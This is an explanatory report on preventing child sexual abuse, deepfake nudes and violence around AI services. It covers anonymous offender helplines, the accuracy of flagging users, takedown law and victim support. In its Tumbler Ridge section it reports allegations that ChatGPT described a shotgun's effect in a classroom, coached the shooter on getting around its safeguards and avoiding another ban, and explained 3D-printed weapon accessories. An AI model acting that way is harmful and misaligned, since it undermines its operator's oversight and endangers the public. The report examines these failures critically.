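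The critics' other main complaint is that self-reports are weak evidence. Lätth and colleagues answer that people in both groups had the same reasons to lie, so lying should not create a difference between them. This is mostly convincing for the placebo trial, where both groups believed they might be getting real therapy, but less so for the waiting-list trials, where only one group had a therapist to please.

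Many people also object to spending money on offenders while victims wait for counselling. This is a real trade-off when one agency pays for both, but a government could take the money from prisons or policing instead. Each person who stops viewing abuse images also reduces the demand for them. Victims are entitled to help regardless of the evidence on offenders, so it makes little sense to have the two services compete for one grant.

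Supporters of anonymous help argue that the authorities learn of very little abuse. *Mandated or Voluntary Treatment of Men Who Committed Child Sexual Abuse* cites a pooled analysis of studies with about nine million participants. When researchers asked people directly, 12.7% reported sexual abuse in childhood, compared with 0.4% in studies that relied on reports from professionals such as teachers. Differences in how the studies define and count abuse probably explain part of the gap, but it is too large for them to explain all of it, so treatment that begins with an arrest can't reach most offenders.

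That argument shows the need for some way to reach undetected offenders, and the trials give modest support to anonymous help. A funder could reasonably pay for an anonymous service if it randomly assigns users to different versions and works as hard to keep them as to recruit them.

The original Prevent It trial ended in 2021, before image generators were widely available, so it couldn't show whether people who gave up photographs of abuse would turn to generated images. Someone who thinks AI images don't count could sincerely report that he had viewed nothing. Canada counts such images as abuse material, and a questionnaire should name them. A service should also ask about them in the first interview, because a man who sees AI images as his way of quitting needs a different conversation from one who sees them as the problem.

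### Referring people from an AI service

An AI company can refer two kinds of people to these services. One has asked for an illegal image and receives a refusal and a warning. The other asks for nothing illegal but tells a chatbot that he is attracted to children and frightened by it, perhaps because a chatbot seems safer to tell than a doctor. If the company treats his message like the first person's request and closes his account, it punishes him for seeking help, and he may not try again.

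The chatbot should answer him calmly and tell him how to reach a person who can help. He may not realize that a conversation with an AI service is usually less private than a call to an anonymous helpline, since the company may know his email address, his payment details and everything he has typed. The chatbot should tell him this so that he can decide how much more to say, and to whom. A reply might read: "I'm glad you wrote this. Having these feelings doesn't mean you will act on them, and trained people can help you. This chat is linked to your account. The helpline below won't ask for your name."

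The link has to suit the person, because some services accept only adults and most work in only a few languages. Prevent It excludes people who are severely ill or at high risk of suicide, so a user in that state needs a crisis line first. Of the 40 Talking for Change clients in the detailed evaluation, 16 were having suicidal thoughts when assessed, and one client told the interviewer that waiting for a place could be dangerous. An AI company therefore needs to check regularly whether each service it lists is open and has room.

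Estimates of how many people will follow a link vary widely. Very few of Pornhub's warnings led to a request for information, but Davy and colleagues cite a figure from Thorn that more than 13% of people who saw its deterrence messages, over 17,000 people, looked for more information about help. The two figures probably rest on different ways of counting people and responses. At Thorn's rate, 100,000 messages would produce about 13,000 enquiries, compared with about 60 at Pornhub's. A helpline could easily handle 60 enquiries but would be overwhelmed by 13,000. A company should therefore start with a small share of its users, measure the response, and pay for extra staff before it extends the link to everyone.

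The helpline can learn which wording works without tracking anyone. If half of the users see one message and half see another, and each message has a single web address shared by everyone who sees it, the helpline can count arrivals from each. It can also ask callers how they heard about the service.

A chatbot can more safely help someone prepare for a first call, for instance by working out what he wants to ask, than give the therapy itself. Nobody has shown that Prevent It works without its therapists, and the sympathetic human may be the part that helps. An AI company that keeps records of the sessions also can't offer the anonymity that made people come. Some companies will still be tempted to automate the therapy, because Prevent It's therapists already worked from a bank of prepared responses.

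### Would-be violent and cyber offenders

Help also exists for people drawn to other kinds of misuse, but it works differently. Exit-Deutschland, which a former police detective and a former neo-Nazi founded in 2000, supports people who want to leave far-right extremism. They typically come disillusioned after years in a movement, so much of the work is tertiary prevention. The work is also hard to do anonymously, because someone leaving a violent group may need a new home and protection from former friends.

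Britain's National Crime Agency runs Cyber Choices, which steers young people with computer skills towards using them legally. Parents and teachers can refer a teenager before he has committed an offence, so it is true secondary prevention. But the police are involved, so a boy who has already attacked a website has good reason to stay away. An independent advice line modelled on Stop It Now could reach him. Neither Exit-Deutschland nor Cyber Choices has been tested in a trial like Prevent It's.

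The larger difficulty is that anonymous help depends on people wanting it. Many CSAM users are ashamed and have tried to stop, but a teenager who hires a booter to knock a rival offline may feel proud of himself, and a fraudster may feel only the need for money. Few people like these will call a helpline, so the British advertisements that reached booter customers while they were searching are a better model. A chatbot asked to help with an attack or a fraud could add a link to a legal hacking competition or to debt advice, which the person might want.

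Someone planning violence is a different case because he may be in despair as well as angry. If he tells a chatbot that he wants to die and kill others, he needs a crisis counsellor immediately, and the company needs people who can judge whether to call the police. An anonymous referral is not enough when he may be about to kill a named person.

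## Deciding what to do about a flagged user

An anonymous service waits for people to come to it, but an AI company can't always do that, because its software flags users who never asked for help. The company can ignore the flag, warn the person, restrict the account, close it, pass a signal to other companies or tell the police. Doing too little may leave a dangerous person alone, while doing too much may send police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

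### Six responses and the law

| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | Many flags are mistakes, jokes or curiosity | Nobody notices the person who means it |
| Warn | Costs an innocent user a few seconds | Probably does little to a committed offender |
| Restrict, for example with a 24-hour pause | May interrupt an impulse, and the company can undo it | Hurts people who need the service for work |
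| Ban | Takes the tool away | The person can open another account, and the company loses sight of them |
| Share a signal with other companies | Makes it harder to carry on elsewhere | A mistake follows the user from one service to the next |
| Tell the police | Officers can visit, search a home and protect a victim | A wrong report can badly hurt an innocent person |

As a rough rule, a company should take a given response when the chance that the flag is right exceeds C/(B + C), where C is the harm of acting against an innocent person and B is the good done by acting against a guilty one. If B and C are equal, the company needs to be more than 50% sure. If B is 99 times as large as C, as it might be when lives are at stake, 1% is enough. B is smaller when a response is less effective, so the company needs to be surer before imposing a ban that the user can get around in five minutes.

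US law requires a company to report apparent child sexual abuse material it becomes aware of, whatever it thinks of the user's intentions, but doesn't require it to search for such material. This reporting duty doesn't cover a user who writes about killing people. Federal privacy law allows, but does not require, a provider to give the police a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

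### How often a flag is right

The chance that a flag is right depends on the test's error rates and on the base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is in the group being screened. Error rates have been published for SChiMRA+, the weekly questionnaire from the Prevent It trial. One item asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to view CSAM if there were no consequences. McMahan and colleagues found that a cutoff of 4.5 worked best. It caught 83.7% of the weekly reports in which people had used CSAM and cleared 63.7% of the rest.

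Suppose a company could give a test this accurate to 10,000 people:

| People who are at risk | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 3,594 | 2% |
| 10% | 837 | 3,267 | 20% |
| 50% | 4,185 | 1,815 | 70% |

The test is the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk by 83.7/36.3, or about 2.3, so odds of 1 to 99 become 2.3 to 99 and even odds become 2.3 to 1. For half of the flags in the first row to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of people who are not at risk, compared with 36% now.

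Even these figures probably overstate the questionnaire's accuracy. McMahan and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same data they then tested it on, and nobody has checked it on a separate group. When they used the answers to predict CSAM use over the following week, the test cleared only 53.1% of participants who did not use it. It did not predict sexual contact with children, though few participants reported any. Most importantly, the participants were anonymous and wanted help, so they had reasons to be honest. A man asked the same question while signing up for an image generator will type zero. The questionnaire is better suited to a clinic, where a therapist can ask about urges without pushing a client to confess to a crime that the therapist might have to report.

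Scanning every user is a poor way to find dangerous people unless the test is extremely accurate, because so few users are dangerous. Dangerous people are much more common in the much smaller group of users who have already asked for an illegal image, so further checks are worth more there. But even after two good checks, most of the people a company has flagged can be innocent. If 100 of a million users make a serious attempt, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 90 real cases and about 10,000 mistakes. If a reviewer then confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the others, 81 real cases and about 200 mistakes remain, so only 29% of the confirmed flags are right.

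Another check helps if it uses different evidence, such as whether the person tried again after a warning, because a second reviewer who reads the same ambiguous sentence will often make the same mistake as the first.

### Flags on images

Images can provide stronger evidence than words. When an upload's hash strictly matches that of a file trained staff have verified as abuse, there is little doubt. Looser matching, such as Amazon's, is less reliable. For previously unseen images, companies use classifiers, models that estimate how likely an image is to be abusive.

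On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for such images and offered it free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America, it also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated, on images that users had uploaded, that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its old one while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flag from the new tool is therefore about twice as likely to be right. This would save reviewers a lot of time, but the estimate isn't enough to work out how often the flags are right. If the old tool's flags were right 20% of the time, the new tool's are right about 38% of the time, but if the old tool's were right only 2% of the time, the new tool's are right about 4%.

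Results from companies that tested it early give a better idea. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The figures measure different things because a reviewer may agree that an image is worrying and still not close the account.

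fal's 72% would not hold everywhere. On a service where abusive images were a tenth as common, and the classifier made mistakes on innocent images at the same rate, only about 20% of the flags would be right. A small company that adopted the tool there and banned people automatically, because it had read that the flags are 72% accurate, could close the accounts of four innocent people for every offender. As one safeguard, OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which makes free safety tools.

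OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document that sets out how a model works and where it fails. This is rare in the field, and it exposed a serious fault. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, and point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish such figures. Until the gap closes, a company shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as a sign that an upload is harmless.

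### What companies do with a flag

OpenAI reports every upload of CSAM and every request for it to NCMEC and bans the account at once, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). Its staff look at a conversation only after a classifier has flagged it. When they see signs that a child is currently being abused, they investigate further and send NCMEC a second report for priority handling. OpenAI also bans users who try to get the model to write sexual stories about minors, but reports them only when apparent CSAM is involved. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban the person. It may cut off a developer who doesn't fix a persistent problem.

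OpenAI bans some users immediately, but the warnings it added to ChatGPT in November 2026 begin with a pause. This is probably because the warnings apply to attempts to find abusive material, while the immediate ban applies to uploading or generating it. A single published list of which act leads to which response would help users.

OpenAI says it sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. Like the CyberTipline totals, that count is a poor measure of the number of offenders. The share of reports that police found useful and the share of bans that the company reversed on appeal would be more informative.

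Banning a user from one service doesn't stop them from moving to another. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies exchange signals about child sexual exploitation, such as usernames, email addresses and file hashes. The company that receives a signal is supposed to treat it as a clue and make its own check. This is the right approach, because a signal makes it more likely that the user is an offender but doesn't prove it. A second company's flag also adds almost no evidence if both companies use the same free classifier, because the same innocent photograph can trigger it at both.

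Sharing information about flagged users between companies is easiest to defend for CSAM, because it is illegal nearly everywhere and reviewers can check the file. For violent talk, companies would be sharing their opinions of a person's state of mind, and no court would correct their mistakes.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after several days of conversations that described gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

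It said it referred users to the police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not seen one here. It also said it had to weigh privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT; OpenAI later found a second account. In September 2026, Mother Jones published an investigation of the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says the investigation alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the advice reportedly included how to avoid another ban. Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge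 Shooter* (2026), a version of the story in a Canadian outlet, quotes the chatbot as telling the shooter, "Just be clever about it."

These are still allegations, and The Canadian Press notes that the Mother Jones article doesn't describe its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist was still waiting for answers from the company. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a further allegation that ChatGPT explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If that is right, the failure after the ban was at least as serious as the decision not to call the police.

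OpenAI changed its rules within weeks of the shooting. It told the Canadian government that its staff could now refer a user even if the user had not named a target, a means and a time, and that mental-health and behavioural experts would help with hard cases. It set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at finding banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have reported the account it closed in June if the new rules had been in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, and the company faces several lawsuits.

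Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police had already been to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. Someone who had seen both OpenAI's record of the conversations and the police's history of visits would have had far more reason to worry than either organization had alone.

### The case for calling earlier

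The old rule's weak point was its requirement that danger be imminent. About eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, so the case was bound to fall short of that test even if the danger was real. During those months, somebody could have talked to the shooter, the family or the school. A ban without a referral is odd in such a case, because the company decides that a person is too dangerous to keep as a customer and then stops watching them.

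The first argument against earlier referral is that most of the people referred to the police would never attack anyone. Many people describe violence to a chatbot, but extremely few go on to kill. Suppose a company flags 100,000 people a year for violent conversations and ten of them will attack someone. If its reviewers pick out eight of the ten and wrongly pick out 1% of the rest, the police get about 1,000 names, and fewer than one in 100 is a future attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the other 1,000, since a quiet visit by a nurse and a plainclothes officer is easier to justify than an armed search. The police also can't look carefully at that many names.

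Mistaken reports harm innocent people. The New York Times described in 2022 how a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected groin at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the photographs, and the company reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. The father had an innocent explanation that any doctor could confirm. Someone who types out a violent fantasy may have no way to prove he didn't mean it. Some people are horrified by their own unwanted thoughts about hurting others, and may describe those thoughts to a chatbot to find out whether they are dangerous people.

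Users may stop talking if they expect a police visit. Therapy services for people who fear they will offend have the same problem, though the Canadian programme found that the duty to report seldom led to an actual report. AI companies have no such record, but they could build one by publishing how many users they refer to the police, what kinds of conversation led to the referrals, and how often the police found nothing. Without these numbers, frightened users will probably assume the worst, and the public can't judge whether the new rules help catch more attackers or only send the police more names.

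A company has options between doing nothing and calling the police. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* describes how OpenAI responds to teenagers who show signs of self-harm. The company may first tell their parents, and may call the police if it sees an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent. A similar approach could work for a teenager who fantasises about violence, unless the parents are part of the danger or own the guns the teenager might use.

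### What a visit from the police does

Earlier referral is worthwhile only if police contact changes what people do. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial in Sacramento, California, by Ariel, Englefield and Denley (2019), in *I heard it through the grapevine*. They randomly chose half of the prolific offenders known to the city's police for a single conversation with an officer. The officer warned them that the police would be watching more closely and told them that help was available if they wanted to give up crime.

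Crime fell by 21.3% among the people the officers spoke to. It also fell by 11.0% among their co-offenders, whom no officer had contacted, and by 15.0% across the whole network. News of the conversations seems to have spread. Ariel and colleagues argue that approaching people before a new offence helped, because threats that follow a specific crime can backfire with some offenders.

The Sacramento trial applies best to people whose guilt is not in doubt, such as a man who has returned after several bans and trades AI-made abuse images with others. If officers visit one member of such a group, the rest may hear of it, though they may know each other only by usernames and cut him off. The trial is much less useful for deciding what to do about a user with no record who has written something alarming, because everyone in its sample had a long criminal history, so the officers weren't going to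 frighten an innocent person.

Other evidence on visits of this kind is weaker. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of programmes that combine threats and help, covers 24 evaluations, none of them randomised trials. *Focused deterrence intervention to reduce serious violence* describes a trial of single visits to serious violent offenders that will compare their arrests, and the harm done by their crimes, over the following 12 months. The trial's results should be more relevant to planned violence.

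A harsher response doesn't always deter more, particularly with young people. *A Large Specific Deterrent Effect of Arrest for Patronizing a Prostitute* reports that arrest deterred men who pay for sex. But it also cites earlier studies in which arrest did not deter juveniles and young adults, and may have led them to offend slightly more than those the police never caught. A 15-year-old boy who has tried to make a fake nude is more like the young people in those earlier studies than the men who paid for sex.

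Trials on domestic violence suggest what might work better. *Reducing the Harm of Intimate Partner Violence* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues) reports a trial of 293 men in the Southampton area of England who had admitted a first, low-risk offence and received a caution. The researchers randomly assigned 154 of them to attend two day-long group workshops as well. According to the University of Cambridge, the workshops cut the harm to victims by more than a quarter. In an older trial in Milwaukee, police either arrested suspects or only warned them. Sherman and Harris (2015) looked up the victims more than 20 years later and found that more had died when the suspect was arrested than when he was only warned. The study counted deaths from all causes and didn't measure how arrest might have led to them, so it is a reason to be careful with arrests but not to stop making them.

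### Five flagged users

The table applies all this to invented cases.

| What the company sees | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One ambiguous request from a user with no history | Refuse and show a warning, with no human review |
| An upload that strictly matches a verified abuse image | Have a trained person check it, report it to NCMEC and close the account |
| A 15-year-old's second attempt to undress a classmate's photograph | Pause the account, show a warning written for his age, and have a person decide whether to report |
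| A man who says he is attracted to children and wants help | No penalty, and a link to an anonymous service |
| Weeks of violent scenarios set in a real, named school, from someone who has already had a ban | Send it to a specialist team the same day, and call the police unless the team finds a convincing innocent explanation |

The last user is the hardest case. Each fact might mean little alone, since many people write violent fiction and many lose accounts. But a real school, a long period and a return after a ban are different kinds of evidence, so together they raise the odds of a real threat much more than three violent messages from one evening would. The team should also check whether the user is a pupil at that school, if the account shows it.

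Whatever the company decides, it should tell users how to appeal, except where doing so could endanger a victim or an investigation. It should also record how each case turned out. After a year it would know roughly how many of its flags were right at each stage, and it could use that to adjust its thresholds instead of relying on an accuracy figure from a company with different users.

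## Limiting the damage and preventing repetition

A company can close a flagged account in minutes, but by then a picture the user made of someone may be on other people's phones. Tertiary prevention has to get those copies removed for the person pictured and keep the user from making another.

### One fake, from discovery to removal

Suppose a friend tells a 24-year-old woman that someone has posted a fake nude of her on a large social network. She will want to look for other copies at once, but *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) explains that her searches can push the picture higher in search results. If an abusive partner has put spying software on her phone, he can also see what she finds. It is safer for the friend to search and to record the web address, account name and time of each post.

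Next she can use StopNCII.org, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, to turn the picture into a hash, or digital fingerprint, on her own phone. Only the hash leaves the phone. Participating companies compare it with what people upload, and block a matching picture once they confirm that it breaks their rules. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports more than 785,000 cases in the service's first four years. Those figures don't show how many uploads the hashes stopped.

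The woman needs a copy of the file to use the service, so she can't hash a fake shared in a chat she doesn't belong to. The 17 partners in late 2025 included Instagram, TikTok, X and Pornhub's owner, but not WhatsApp or Telegram. Edited copies can get past the matching, and the offender can generate another fake from the same photograph, but its hash won't match any on the list.

A British child would instead use Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. *Analysis of Report Remove* explains that IWF staff assess the picture, hash it if it is illegal and share the hash with internet companies. Since 2025, children have been able to say that they think a picture is fake. They did so in 397 reports that year and in 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Some of that rise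 may come from more children noticing the new option.

### The 48-hour rule

The woman also has to get the existing post removed. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces this requirement.

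A valid removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the victim believes in good faith that she didn't consent, and her contact details, according to the National Law Review. The time limit for removal starts only when the request is valid, so an incomplete form can delay removal by days. The FTC has urged platforms to give each request a number so that victims can track it, The Record reports.

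Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that attention to a post peaks within about 30 hours. A platform that takes the full two days can therefore obey the law and still remove the picture after most viewers have seen it. The word "identical" also means that a cropped copy or a second fake may require a new request.

Harlan and colleagues want platforms to hide a reported picture at once and check the report afterwards. The rule for flagged users supports this approach. If leaving a real case online does 20 times as much harm as briefly hiding a lawful picture, a platform should hide any picture whose report has more than about a 5% chance of being true. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, worries that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material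 in good faith, and doesn't require them to offer an appeal. Hiding first is much easier to defend if the person who posted the picture can get the decision reviewed quickly.

From February to May 2026, Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. They found it confusing and hard on victims. Google, for example, required three conditions to be met at once, while Meta could accept the depicted person's report as evidence that she hadn't consented. Some platforms hid reported content only from the person who reported it, who might think it had been removed while everyone else could still see it.

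### How quickly images come down

Li and colleagues tested X in 2024. They generated 50 nude pictures of people who don't exist, posted them from ten accounts, and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. *A Law of One's Own* (2024), by largely the same team, tracked copyright reports about intimate images across the web.

| What the researchers reported | Gone within about two days | Gone by the end |
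|---|---|---|
| 25 fakes on X, as copyright violations | 25 | 25 |
| 25 fakes on X, as non-consensual nudity | 0 | 0 after three weeks |
| 70,502 links on many websites, as copyright violations | 4% | Under half after 60 days |

In the third row, other people had filed the reports and the researchers only timed the removals.

X had a legal duty to act on copyright reports but, at the time, not on the others, which is probably why it treated them so differently. This is a reason to expect the 48-hour rule to help. But the test was small. X suspended all five accounts in the copyright group, so those five suspensions could account for all 25 removals.

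The third row shows that a legal duty does much less outside the big platforms. Most of those reports came from performers protecting paid material, but the sites people reported most for other intimate images were small. Some hosts are outside the United States, where a US law has little force. Copyright is also a poor substitute for a privacy law. It usually belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may be the abuser, and a copyright report gives the victim's name and address to the person who posted the picture.

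Local hotlines seem to speed up the removal of child abuse images. The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, the international network of such hotlines, says that having a local member cuts removal times from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4. Those figures are the extremes, and countries with a hotline probably also have more cooperative hosting companies, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

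### Enforcement so far

Much of the early enforcement was by letter. In May the FTC reminded 15 large companies of their duties and warned 12 nudify sites that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, 1,000 of them could cost about $53 million, which would bankrupt most nudify businesses but not Meta. The FTC relies partly on victims to find violations, and *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells them where to complain if a platform hasn't removed the images within 48 hours of a request.

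Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Act too. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the US campaign group National Center on Sexual Exploitation, describes the first cases. Federal agencies seized two website domains that distributed sexual fakes. In April a 37-year-old man who had more than 100 AI models on his phone pleaded guilty to publishing such images. He had also harassed his victims by phone and text.

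The threat of punishment alone did not shrink the trade. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill in late April 2025, and a leading deepfake site closed a week later. For each forum, they used the trend in other kinds of pornography to estimate how many fakes people would have posted without either event, a method called synthetic control.

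Posting of fakes stayed at or above that estimate on all three forums, and requests for new ones rose. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't follow individual users, so they can't show how many came from the closed site. On one forum the rise began before either event, and better AI tools could have made fakes grow faster than other pornography anyway. Still, the data would have shown a large fall. They end before the 48-hour rule began, so its effect has to be tested separately.

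The woman in the example could go to the police, but she first has to know who posted the picture. US federal law covers publishing a fake but not making one. Britain, South Korea and Australia have made both a crime. NCOSE is campaigning for another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who distribute AI-made images of them or threaten to.

### Looking after the victim

Li and colleagues cite research that found around half of victims contemplate suicide, so support should start before every copy is gone, and a counsellor should ask about suicidal thoughts early. Every report makes the victim look at the picture again, but a helpline worker or friend can file many of them for her, and Google's rules allow for a representative. Whoever helps should tell her that some copies may never come down, so that she doesn't make her recovery depend on removing them all.

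Fraud victims have a simpler remedy, at least in principle, because a refund makes up for the loss even if the thief keeps the money. Victims should therefore call their bank first, before the money is transferred again. But desperate victims also attract a second round of fraud. The FTC (2026) alleges that one company misled sextortion victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the threats, and announced in October 2026 that a court had temporarily halted the company. Removal services that charge large upfront fees deserve the same suspicion, particularly since StopNCII is free.

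### When a victim tells a chatbot

Young victims of online sexual abuse may be more likely to tell an AI than anyone official. Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) reports on an early 2026 survey of almost 2,000 people aged 16 to 18 by Adelaide University's Australian Cybercrime Observatory. Of those who had experienced online sexual abuse, 18.7% had told an AI about it, and 13.2% had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline.

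These percentages cover only victims. If there were 400 of them, the two figures would represent about 75 and 53 people. The survey shows that a chatbot will often be in a position to help when no professional knows what happened. Because the second figure leaves out parents and friends, it isn't evidence that chatbots are replacing the people teenagers trust most.

The chatbot should first find out whether the person is in danger, from someone else or from themselves. It should ask them not to upload the picture, because a sexual image of a child is illegal and would trigger a report. It shouldn't press for details, because the police may need to ask about them later, or promise confidentiality that the company can't provide. It also shouldn't assume that the victim is a girl. Girls in the survey experienced more online sexual abuse overall, but boys were significantly more likely to be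 targets when AI was involved.

After that, one suitable next step helps more than a long list. A reply might read: "I'm sorry this happened. The person who made the picture is to blame. Please don't send it to me. Are you safe right now? If you're under 18 and in the UK, Report Remove can help you get it taken down, and I can help you work out how to tell an adult you trust."

A chatbot can also help a victim write a formal report. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent asks a victim what happened, checks its summary with them and drafts the report. In one example, intimate pictures had appeared on WhatsApp. The draft named the contact who shared them, recorded the victim's suspicion of an ex-partner, and listed the origin as unknown. The agent left it to the victim to fill in the personal details and send the report.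 The victim has to check every line first, because a chatbot that stated the suspicion as fact could put a false accusation in a police file.

### What treatment does after a conviction

Researchers can check whether convicted people are convicted again, but the evidence on treatment is still weak. *@myTabu* (Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues, 2021), the plan for a German trial, cites two reviews. One, a review of earlier meta-analyses, put the average effect of treating sexual offenders at 0.36 standard deviations. If 20% of untreated offenders would reoffend, an effect that size would lower the share to about 12%. But the other, which covered people who had abused children, found that 18% of the treated and 20% of the untreated reoffended, an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations.

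Most of the studies behind such figures were too small, and many lacked a proper comparison group. An untreated group that includes people who refused therapy or dropped out probably contains more people who would reoffend anyway, which makes the therapy look better than it is. The same problem affects the finding that treatment works better in the community than in institutions (0.33 against 0.20), since courts tend to lock up the more dangerous offenders. A small benefit seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

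For men convicted only of CSAM offences, there is little recorded reoffending to reduce. McMahan and colleagues cite a five-year reconviction rate of about 4% for any sexual offence, as well as rates of 1.4% for offences involving physical contact and 4.8% for new CSAM offences. The rate for new CSAM offences can't be higher than the rate for all sexual offences in the same group, so the figures probably describe different groups of men.

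If treatment cut reconvictions from 4% to 3%, a service would have to treat 100 men to prevent one reconviction, though that reconviction might represent many undetected offences. Intensive therapy therefore makes most sense for the minority at high risk, and the rest need a cheaper intervention.

@myTabu is an attempt at a cheaper option, an online programme for people on community supervision in Germany after a conviction for child abuse or CSAM. They have trouble finding therapy, since 87% of psychotherapists in one survey said they would not treat people who had abused children. The programme has six modules of four weekly sessions, on subjects such as managing emotions, solving problems and attitudes that excuse abuse. An online coach comments on the exercises, and participants can earn up to €120. The comparison group gets a programme of the same length on subjects such as sleep and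 nutrition.

The researchers planned to enrol 582 people, measure their risk factors by questionnaire and check official records for five years. Using records avoids one weakness of the Prevent It trial, but 582 people may be too few to show whether the programme reduces reoffending. If 6% of the comparison group reoffended and the programme halved that rate, there would be about 17 reoffenders in one group of 291 and 9 in the other, a difference that chance alone could produce. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,500 people. The questionnaires are more sensitive, but participants may be careful about what they admit because their supervision officers can message them in the same app.

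*Engagement in a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses* (Schröder, Tozdan and colleagues, 2025) reports how much people who joined between March 2021 and March 2022 used the programmes. The researchers kept the comparison between the two groups hidden to avoid influencing the final analysis. The reconviction results can't be complete before March 2027, five years after the end of that first recruitment year.

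The trial plan and the reviews it cites predate the wide availability of AI image generators, so the 4% figure may not hold for men convicted only for generated images. Some of them may never have looked for photographs of real abuse, while others may have switched to AI because it seemed safer.

### Children who make fakes of classmates

A 15-year-old who has used an app to make a fake nude of a classmate needs a different response from a man with a collection of abuse images. Most young people caught for a sexual offence are not caught for another. Michael Caldwell, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, pooled 106 sets of data in 2016 and found that about 5% of young offenders had a new recorded sexual offence over roughly five years. In studies from 2000 onwards, the figure was under 3%. Few of those cases can have involved fakes, but the low rates are a reason not to assume that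 a first offence will lead to more.

Schools' responses to AI nudes of pupils have ranged from a brief suspension to expelling a victim in Louisiana who hit the boy she blamed. Courts have more options. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz, Spain, gave 15 pupils a year's probation for making and spreading AI nudes of girls they knew, and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

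The best argument for keeping most first cases out of court comes from a 2010 Campbell Collaboration review by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues. It combined 29 randomised trials in which young offenders either went through the juvenile justice system or were diverted from it. On average, those who went through the system offended slightly more afterwards. The trials mostly concerned minor offences and none dealt with AI images, so the result applies only loosely here, but it is consistent with the earlier studies in which arrest failed to deter juveniles. A convicted teenager can also lose friends, schooling and later jobs that might have kept him out of trouble.

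Victims have good reason to object if "non-criminal" means that nothing happens. The girl may have to sit in the same classroom as the boy the next morning, while his friends learn that the school doesn't care. A serious non-criminal response puts the burden on him. He changes class instead of her and signs an agreement to stay away from her, like the ones used in Shifting Boundaries. Once the police agree, an adult checks that he has deleted every copy. He and his parents meet a specialist to work out why he did it, because a boy who acted on a dare needs different help from one who acted on a grudge. He apologises only if she wants to hear it.

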